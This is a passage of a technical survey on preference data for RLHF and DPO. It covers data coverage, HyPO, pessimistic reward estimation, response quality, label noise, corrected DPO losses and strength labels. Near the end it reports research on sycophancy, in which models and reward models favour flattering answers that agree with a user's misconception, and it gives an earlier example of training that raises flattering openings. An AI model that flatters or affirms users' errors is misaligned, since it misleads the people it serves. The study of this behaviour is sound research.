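Song and colleagues tested how much it matters which responses the data contains, using a toy setting with 100 responses. Each response had 16 numerical features, and its true reward was a weighted sum of them. They labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward still made the best response more likely, because the compared responses varied enough to determine every feature's weight. When they repeated the test with 500 unrelated responses, half of them never compared, DPO again moved probability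 to the uncompared half. This time nothing connected those responses' rewards to the labels, so the shift could just as well make the policy worse.

Real language models lie between these cases. Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair and found that the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and most other responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. But when they trained for one step on a batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The probability that the chosen responses lose has to go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared. This may be useful, as when the unseen best response gained probability in the toy example, or it may favour responses that people would dislike.

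### Adding fresh samples without fresh labels

If DPO's weakness is that it checks the KL divergence only on old responses, one repair is to check it on new ones, as Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) does. At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This requires neither labels for the new responses nor a reward model. In the three-response example, HyPO would break the tie firmly in favour of P. Of all the policies that share the lowest DPO loss, the one closest to the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.105.

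The comparison of the two methods used a dataset of Reddit summaries with human preferences, two small open Pythia models, and GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

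The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a baseline model's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% before training to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. The team trained only the last four layers of this model to save computation, so the results may understate the effect of either method.

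HyPO's win rate on the summaries was still lower than published win rates for PPO. Coverage therefore explains part of the difference between DPO and online RLHF, but probably not all of it. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the reward implied by a policy.

### Distrusting the reward where data are thin

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy equally, including departures that the data strongly support. In principle, it would be better to discourage only responses about which the data provide little information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses such a method for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features.

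The standard approach fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the usual reward-model loss, and has the policy pick the response with the highest score. In one case with only four responses, this policy's average reward is provably at least 0.1 below the best policy's, however many comparisons it learns from.

More data can fail to help even when every label is drawn from people's actual preferences. Suppose labellers compare A with B 10,000 times, but compare C with A only once. If people prefer A to C 80% of the time, C has a 20% chance of winning that comparison. When C wins, maximum likelihood gives it as high a score as the model allows, and the policy picks C. The true difference in reward between A and C is log 4, or about 1.39, so the average loss in reward is about 0.28. Another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce this loss.

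The pessimistic alternative considers every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It rates each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. After one win for C, many reward functions that put C well below A still fit the labels, so a policy that chooses C gets a low rating and the method stays with A. Zhu and colleagues prove that in their four-response case the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. More generally, the method needs good coverage only of the responses that the best policy would give, a weaker requirement than either of Song and colleagues' conditions.

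Nobody can search through all the plausible reward functions when the reward model is a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as a practical substitute, and take their theorem as a justification for it. Song and colleagues conjecture that the penalty is too weak to give the same guarantee, because it permits large changes in rare responses. Pessimism also has a drawback, because if C really is the best response, a pessimistic policy will keep avoiding it until somebody compares it more often.

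### Whether the chosen response has to be good

Besides coverage, meaning which responses appear in the data, developers have to decide how good those responses should be. Two careful studies from 2025 seem to support opposite choices, although both trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of human-written conversations. For each prompt, they gathered five responses and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations of these responses and measured the resulting models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

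| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response shifted the result by at most 2.9 points. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so the team built further datasets to separate the effects. Better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap was held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale. Widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points while keeping the chosen responses fixed raised the win rate only from 28.4 to 29.2.

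The differences were mostly smaller on other benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 78.6% to 80.8% across the UltraFeedback runs in the table. Every Open Assistant 2 run scored below the untrained model on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that a model is unlikely to do much better than the responses it learns to prefer.

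Geng and colleagues trained a model that did much better than the responses it learned to prefer. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes. They used the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference dataset, took the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

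On AlpacaEval 2, the 3-billion-parameter model that generated the chosen responses scored 17.8, and the model trained on them scored 36.1. Pan and colleagues got about the same score with the best of five responses, but Geng and colleagues started from many more prompts (271,000), so the two results are not directly comparable.

A theorem about a simpler problem, classifying points with a straight boundary, shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each model is represented by a direction, and its skill is the cosine α of the angle between that direction and the correct one. For example, the student might have α = 0.8 (about 80% accuracy), while the chosen labels come from a teacher with α = 0.3 (about 60%) and the rejected labels from a teacher with α = 0.1 (about 53%). Imitating either teacher would make the student less accurate. But DPO-style training pushes the student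 towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and the difference between the teachers' directions has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the correct direction.

Whether this helps depends on the rest of the difference, which is error. Geng and colleagues show that the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the values for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and $s$ measures how far the error in the teachers' difference lines up with the student's own error. In the example, $s$ must be below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $s$ is close to zero and most pairs of teachers work. Language models trained on much the same text may well share errors, however, and then the condition can fail. The left-hand side also shrinks as the student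 approaches perfection, so a fixed pair of teachers has less and less to offer.

The ceiling does not hold as a general rule, as Pan and colleagues' own formula for the trained policy suggests. The formula multiplies the reference policy by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. They argue for a ceiling from the case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, in which the trained policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. At β = 0.1, however, a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Training then exaggerates what distinguishes the chosen responses and can go well beyond them.

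The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, which matched a low-quality response against the worst one, still doubled the win rate on UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters up to a point. They built 21 datasets from all the pairings of seven Qwen models. Scores rose with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, and added little after that. The best gain was smaller when the chosen responses came from Qwen 1.5B, which is clearly weaker than that model.

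The remaining disagreement is whether chosen responses much better than the model's own are worth obtaining. Pan and colleagues' win rates kept rising up to the top tier of response quality, while Geng and colleagues' averages did not. The studies graded quality on different scales and emphasised different benchmarks, so either could be right for its own setting. AlpacaEval 2 rewards conversational style, which may keep improving with better examples after mathematics and factual recall have stopped improving.

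Training on two of Geng and colleagues' datasets made the model worse. In both datasets, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training, and the researchers suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid rejected answers that were better than anything it could write.

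### Why data go stale

Because coverage depends on the policy, an unchanged dataset can lose coverage as the policy is trained. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's responses open by flattering the user, and that training raises this to 1 in 10. A thousand pairs of responses sampled from the original model contain about two such openings, and a thousand pairs from the trained model contain about 200. The old labels are still correct, but very few of them apply to the flattering openings that the trained model now often produces.

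Old pairs also run out of things to teach. Kim and colleagues show that, to a close approximation, each training step changes the implied reward of a response in proportion to

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{wins}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{wins})$$

where $P_{\text{true}}$ is how often people prefer the response to its rivals in the data, and $P_{\text{model}}$ is how often the model's implied rewards predict they will. DPO starts with a prediction of 0.5 for every pair. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, the initial difference is 0.4. Once the model predicts 88%, the difference is 0.02, and the same pair gives a twentieth of the push.

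The natural remedy is to train in rounds, and after each round to sample new pairs from the trained model, label them, and make that model the reference policy for the next round. Kim and colleagues recommend this iterative form of DPO because it moves both the data and the reference policy towards better responses. It also means paying for new labels each round.

Several experiments support using fresh, on-policy data. Song and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024), who tested various explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that on-policy sampling was indispensable. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% on-policy responses into UltraFeedback pairs with high-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With low-quality chosen responses, the same 10% added only 1.9 points. In the high-quality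 runs, however, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points.

The delta learning results suggest that on-policy data are not necessary. The pairs all came from Qwen models, yet they improved a model from a different family as much as the Tülu 3 data did. Sun and colleagues' finding that on-policy pairs help some models more than others also supports this. Sampling new rejected responses from the current policy adds little if the chosen responses stay fixed. Pan and colleagues predicted that DPO on such pairs would be almost the same as imitating the chosen responses, and their results matched the prediction, with win rates of 37.6 against 35.8 on UltraFeedback and 19.0 against 18.7 on Open Assistant 2.

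One reason to expect mixed results is that on-policy sampling improves coverage of the model's current behavior, including its faults, but cannot supply a good answer that the model never gives. If a model always fails a certain kind of proof, both responses in each pair will be failed proofs, and the labeler can only choose the less bad one. The obvious way to show the model a correct proof is to include responses from other sources.

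### Choosing pairs by what the model can learn from them

If some preference pairs improve a model more than others, developers who choose pairs well need fewer labels. A common method is to sample several responses, score them, and pair the best with the worst. Pan and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Khaki and colleagues, pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well, which would make sense if the chosen response matters most. Some researchers favour pairs with the widest gap in scores, while others find that moderate gaps work better.

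Kim and colleagues' expression suggests a more direct criterion, which is to pick the responses where the model's estimate of how often people prefer them is furthest from the true rate. But nobody knows that rate until people have labelled the responses.

Zhu and colleagues describe a rule for choosing pairs of responses before they are labelled. It selects the pair whose difference in features is least well represented in the comparisons so far. The variance of a feature's estimated weight is roughly proportional to one over the number of relevant comparisons. If 10,000 existing pairs differ only in length and 10 differ only in whether the answer cites a source, an eleventh pair about citations reduces the variance of the citation weight by about 9%, while one more pair about length reduces the variance of the length weight by 0.01%. The rule does not depend on whether people care about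 citations, and it needs a good description of the features, which for a language model is itself learned.

A pair's value also depends on the reference policy, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make clear. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best RLHF policy gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

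Suppose the reference policy is 148 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, so the first term on the right is −5. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the second term is 2. The sum is −3, so the best policy still produces the rejected response 20 times as often as the chosen one. DPO can therefore reduce its loss on such a pair throughout training without reversing the ranking. At β = 0.1, the second term is 10, so the sum is 5 and the ranking reverses.

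Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives when this happens, and they propose a constraint that forces the policy to rank the chosen response above the rejected one. Their conclusion is debatable because, with full coverage and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods arrive at the same policy, including the wrong ranking. The error therefore comes from the reference policy and the choice of β. The condition is still useful for choosing data. Before training, a developer can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities for each pair and find those where it favors the rejected response so strongly that no plausible reward difference would reverse the ranking at the planned β. More labels for those pairs would not help, but lowering β would, and so would first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did when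 the data came from a different model.

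## Random error in human labels

Human labels are often wrong. Some of the errors are label noise, meaning random errors that average out as independent labels accumulate. If each labeller independently picks the wrong response 20% of the time, a majority of three labellers is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the errors can average out only during training, across similar pairs.

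### How often labellers agree

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, points out that no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct. Researchers therefore have to estimate noise indirectly, and the simplest way is to have two people label the same pairs. If one response is clearly better and each person picks the wrong one with probability ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

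$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

If two labellers each err independently on 20% of comparisons, they agree on 68% of them. Estimating the error rate from agreement is harder, because people also disagree about responses that are nearly equal in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of labels favour the better response. Two labellers then agree only 61% of the time, even if neither is careless.

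Another approach is to test one labeller against several others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, did this for HelpSteer3-Preference. For pairs with at least three judgements, they withheld one judgement and, if the others all favoured the same response, checked whether the withheld one did too. The withheld labeller agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases when the others' preference was weak (averaging 1 to 1.5 on the three-point strength scale), and in all 3,929 cases when it was stronger.

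NVIDIA's filter explains most of the almost perfect reliability these figures suggest. It allowed a spread of at most two points among the three scores it kept. If two labellers gave a pair a 2 and the third gave it a −1, the scores would be three points apart and the filter would exclude the pair from the published dataset. The only split that survives is 1, 1 and −1, or its mirror image, which averages a third of a point and rounds to a tie. In every pair with a published winner, the three remaining labellers therefore have to agree on which response is better, and a secondary check by Khorasani and colleagues found that they did. The agreement rates show how strict the filter was, but they are little evidence of how often the annotators erred before it was applied.

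### Labels that a model finds suspicious

Many datasets have no repeated judgements to compare, so researchers use a model to look for doubtful labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an open-source tool called Cleanlab in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Cleanlab flags an example when a classifier that was not trained on it confidently predicts a different label. The share of flagged labels varied greatly.

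| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. In HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators rated responses individually.

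A flagged label may be correct, because the classifier can be wrong, especially about an unusual prompt. The classifier also misses errors that follow a pattern. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, it learns to predict high ratings for long answers and flags none of these errors.

How the researchers framed the task probably explains much of the difference between HelpSteer and HH-RLHF. Their method predicts a label for each response on its own, which suits HelpSteer because its annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers counted a response as good if its rating was above the dataset's median, so an annotator's error could matter only if it moved the rating across the median.

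HH-RLHF records only which of two responses annotators preferred. Pan, Yang and colleagues do not explain how they turned these comparisons into labels for single responses, but the obvious way is to count every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one then counts as bad, and a poor answer that beat a worse one counts as good. The classifier is not given the other response, so it will rate many correct labels as implausible.

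A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every label is correct and both responses in a pair are drawn at random from the same pool. A response that is better than 70% of the pool wins 70% of its comparisons, so the best guess is that it was chosen, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over the whole pool, the best guess contradicts 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct.

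*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF at about 25–30%, which is about 9 to 14 points lower than the flagged share. With a gap this large, neither figure is safe to use as the dataset's error rate.

### What random flips do to a dataset

Suppose that without errors, a fraction $p$ of labellers would prefer response A to response B, and that a random error then reverses each label with probability ε. A recorded label favours A if the labeller preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and one did. The probability of this is

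$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

If each label is flipped with probability ε, a preference's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, a 90% preference is recorded as 74%, and an even split stays even. As long as ε is below one half, the response that most people prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons.

To recover $p$ from noisy labels, one can subtract ε from the observed share and divide by 1 − 2ε. The division also magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same precision takes roughly

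$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many labels. For ε = 0.2 this is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times as many. For ε = 0.39 it is 1/0.0484, or about 21 times. The formula is accurate for close pairs and too optimistic for clear ones, because flips also make the labels themselves more variable. At $p$ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the true factor is about 6.

The next table applies these formulas to pairs in which one response is clearly better.

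| Flip rate | Two labellers agree | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Measured accuracy of a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 | 80% |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 | 70% |
| 39% | 52% | 21 | 61% |
| 45% | 50.5% | 100 | 55% |

The 39% row gives another reason not to read HH-RLHF's flagged share as a rate of random flips. If 39% of labels were flipped at random, two labellers would agree on clear pairs only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

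The formula also helps decide whether to collect several labels for each pair. If individual labels are wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, which reduces the factor from 2.8 to 1.6. But each pair now needs three labels, so the total is 4.8 times the number needed with error-free labels. If new pairs are easy to generate, a developer with a fixed number of labels learns more by labelling each pair once and covering more pairs. Repeated labels are still useful for measuring noise and building test sets.

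### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held back from the same dataset, so the test labels contain the same kind of errors as the training labels. A reward model that always identified the better response would disagree with every flipped test label, so its measured accuracy would be 1 − ε. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)$a$, by the same reasoning as for preferences.

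A score of 74% could therefore come from a reward model that is right 90% of the time, if 20% of the test labels are flipped. Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between reward models. True accuracies of 90% and 85% appear as 74% and 71% at that noise level, and at ε = 0.39 they appear only 1.1 points apart, so telling which model is better takes a much larger test set.

The ceiling applies only to random errors. If labellers share a bias, a reward model can learn it and score higher on the test by reproducing it. Pairs with similar rewards lower the ceiling further, even when every labeller is careful. When the reward gap is 1, a perfect model can match only 73% of labels.

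### What noise does to the trained model

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how different rates and types of label noise affect policies on two tasks. At noise rates below 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered alignment performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model's win rate was still above one half when 45% of the labels were wrong, and fell below that only when the labels were completely random.

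The factor 1 − 2ε would suggest this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% noise reduces the signal from 0.8 to 0.6, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to zero. Moderate noise also matters less because additional comparisons bring diminishing returns. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons with 20% flips is equivalent to about 108,000 clean ones. The gains in Aouad and colleagues' experiment depended on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which falls by only 8%.

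Im and Li developed a theory of how noise affects a model after a limited number of training steps. They represent each prompt by the model's final internal vector, a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The prompts fall into two groups, which differ in which of two responses is the correct preference. The points in each group cluster around a central direction, more tightly when a concentration parameter γ is larger. Random flips then corrupt the labels of $N$ training examples.

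If the two groups are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly stays close to zero as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The big-O term is the quantity in brackets times some constant. The flip rate must stay at least this far below one half, and the required margin shrinks as the dataset grows. Solving for $N$ shows that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor from the simple flip calculation appears again, and the new term $\gamma$ means that noise does more damage when the two kinds of prompt are hard to distinguish. Near $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the error rate rises almost linearly towards one half.

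To test this, Im and Li used DPO and two related losses to train Llama-3.1-8B on two collections of statements, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about willingness to make acausal trades. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Within each collection, they compared the average vectors for the two kinds of statement, which were 5.1 apart for safety and 18.3 apart for trades. Accuracy began its steady decline at a lower noise rate on the safety collection than on the trades collection. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements and resisted noise better, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both.

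The same error rate can thus be harmless for one dataset and model and damaging for another. But the theory and the experiment both measure whether the model ranks pairs correctly, and a model that ranks them well can still write poor answers of a kind the pairs did not include.

### A corrected DPO loss

With enough data, ordinary DPO still ranks two responses correctly under uniform flips, but it underestimates the difference between them. A 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), the recorded preference falls to 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. At this flip rate, the estimated gap can't exceed $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or 1.39, so a disastrous response can look hardly worse than a mediocre one.

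*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this by changing the loss. Let $z$ be the model's implied reward gap in favour of the truly better response, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the DPO loss when the label is right. When the label is wrong, the loss is $\ell(-z)$, which equals $\ell(z) + z$. Averaged over the flips, the loss is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\big(\ell(z)+z\big) = \ell(z) + \varepsilon z$$

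The unwanted term $\varepsilon z$ penalises the model for ranking the pair correctly with confidence. Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the correction has to use the recorded gap $s$, the gap in favour of whichever response the label names. It equals $z$ for a correct label and $-z$ for a wrong one, so its average is $(1-2\varepsilon)z$. Subtracting $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the recorded gap from each pair's loss cancels the unwanted term on average:

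$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(s) = \ell(s) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,s = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-s)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss in the second form, which subtracts a share of the loss for the reversed label.

For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and the model correctly favours A by a gap of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. Since the label is A 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.51. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65, and with the same weights they average 0.31, the loss that a clean label would have given.

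The correction restores the right average without recovering the lost information. The two corrected losses are 1.67 apart instead of 1, so each label has more influence on training, and the number of labels needed remains high. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the recorded gap grows. This is harmless if many similar pairs share the same parameters, since right and wrong labels then push those parameters in opposite directions. But a large network that can fit each pair separately can lower its loss indefinitely by becoming more confident about every label, including the wrong ones.

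The method assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, that this rate is below one half, and that the developer knows it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real rates between 5% and 20%. The correction subtracts 0.06 times the recorded gap at 5% and 0.33 times at 20%, so a poor guess at the rate can change the correction considerably. *CleanRM* (2026) trains the reward model on a small set of clean feedback as well as the noisy labels.

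### When hard prompts attract more errors

A labeller is more likely to make a mistake when comparing two proofs than when comparing two greetings. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore assumes that the chance of a flipped label depends on the content and on how the two responses compare.

Suppose that half of the pairs are easy, with 5% of labels flipped, and half are hard, with 45% flipped. A developer who uses the average rate of 25% subtracts half of the recorded gap from each loss. This is far too much for easy pairs. Their average loss becomes $\ell(z) - 0.4z$, which falls without limit as the model grows more confident, so the model becomes overconfident on them. For hard pairs, the correction is too small. Their average loss becomes $\ell(z) + 0.4z$, the same as in ordinary DPO with 40% of the labels wrong, so the model still learns little from them.

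Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold with the average flip rate if rates vary from pair to pair. This seems reasonable if the error-prone pairs are spread evenly through the data, but doubtful if they cluster on one kind of prompt. If more than half of the labels on some kind of prompt are wrong, the error has become a bias, and no amount of data will reveal the right preference there.

A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depended on the features of the responses. At a 40% flip rate, the highest tested, a noise-aware estimator reduced the relative error from DPO's 0.87 to 0.63 when flips were random, but only from 0.90 to 0.85 when they depended on features. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that look unreliable, had the lowest average error in the second setting, but no method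 recovered the right direction at a 40% flip rate.

Estimating a separate noise level for each prompt would help, but it cannot be done from labels alone. In a model that Khorasani and colleagues describe, the probability of preferring a response is $\sigma(\Delta r/q)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $q$ is the prompt's noise level. Doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. If 60% of labels favour one response, it may be only slightly better and the labellers careful, or much better and the labellers careless. Separating the reward gap from the noise level requires something else, such as trusted labels or an assumption that similar prompts have similar noise.

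Developers can also remove suspicious labels before or during training. *Clean First, Align Later* found that removing them worked better than reversing them, and that a smaller, cleaner dataset could outperform a larger, noisier one. Pan, Yang and colleagues have the reward model ignore labels that conflict with those of similar responses. With 20% of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels flipped, this reduced the model's mean squared error on clean labels from 0.089 to 0.057. The effect on a policy was smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, was 0.745 with this reward model and 0.727 with an ordinary one. Removal is risky if errors cluster on hard prompts, because it discards comparisons where the dataset is already least informative. Some of the discarded labels will also have been right.

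### Labels that record how much better

Some annotation schemes ask how much better the preferred response is. In principle this helps with noise, because a "slightly better" is more likely to be a mistake than a "much better", and training could rely on it less. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe several ways to use this information:

- Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss. The margin ran from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better", so a strong preference demanded a wider gap.
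- HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, which gives strong preferences more weight.
- Other developers treat the strength as a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The weakest label then asks for a reward gap of only 0.6, and the strongest for 2.9.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by intuition. They instead assume that an annotator's choice of category depends on which thresholds the reward gap falls between, and they learn the thresholds from the data along with the rewards. They report that their method matches or beats the older ones, and their models predict the strength to within one category about 85% of the time.

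The evidence that strength labels improve the final policy is modest. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models on HelpSteer3-Preference with fixed margins and compared their answers with those of models trained with plain DPO, using a reward model as judge. The 1-billion-parameter model won 50.5% and 50.6% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, which is no improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model won 58.1% and 54.8%.

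Their full method also adjusts for response length and learns a scale for each prompt that makes the loss more or less sensitive. The larger model's win rates were 68.0% and 65.3% with the full method, and 62.0% and 56.6% without the learned scale. Much of the improvement therefore came from parts of the method other than the strength labels. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers caution that the learned scale may reflect task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models as well as noise in the labels.

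## Shared bias and real disagreement among human labellers

When most labellers make the same mistake, extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose 60% of labellers pick the worse of two responses to some kind of question. A majority vote among three labellers is then wrong 65% of the time, among five 68%, and among 101 about 98%.

Collecting more labels also helps little when people want different things. If 60% of users like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that split, but a developer still has to decide what to do about the 40%.

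### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, and then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human label from these features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

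No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances. Agreement and truthfulness conflict only when the user is wrong, and an average over all prompts doesn't show which one labellers favour in those cases.

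"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested preferences using 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a sycophantic one that agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder, as measured by how likely Claude 2 thought it was to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the sycophantic response higher 95% of the time across the whole set.

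These rates are weak evidence about ordinary data, because the team had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 samples to be as convincing as possible. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes. Either the response persuaded them or they already held the misconception. More crowdworkers with the same knowledge and no way to check the responses would tend to make the same mistakes.

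### Assertive answers and long answers

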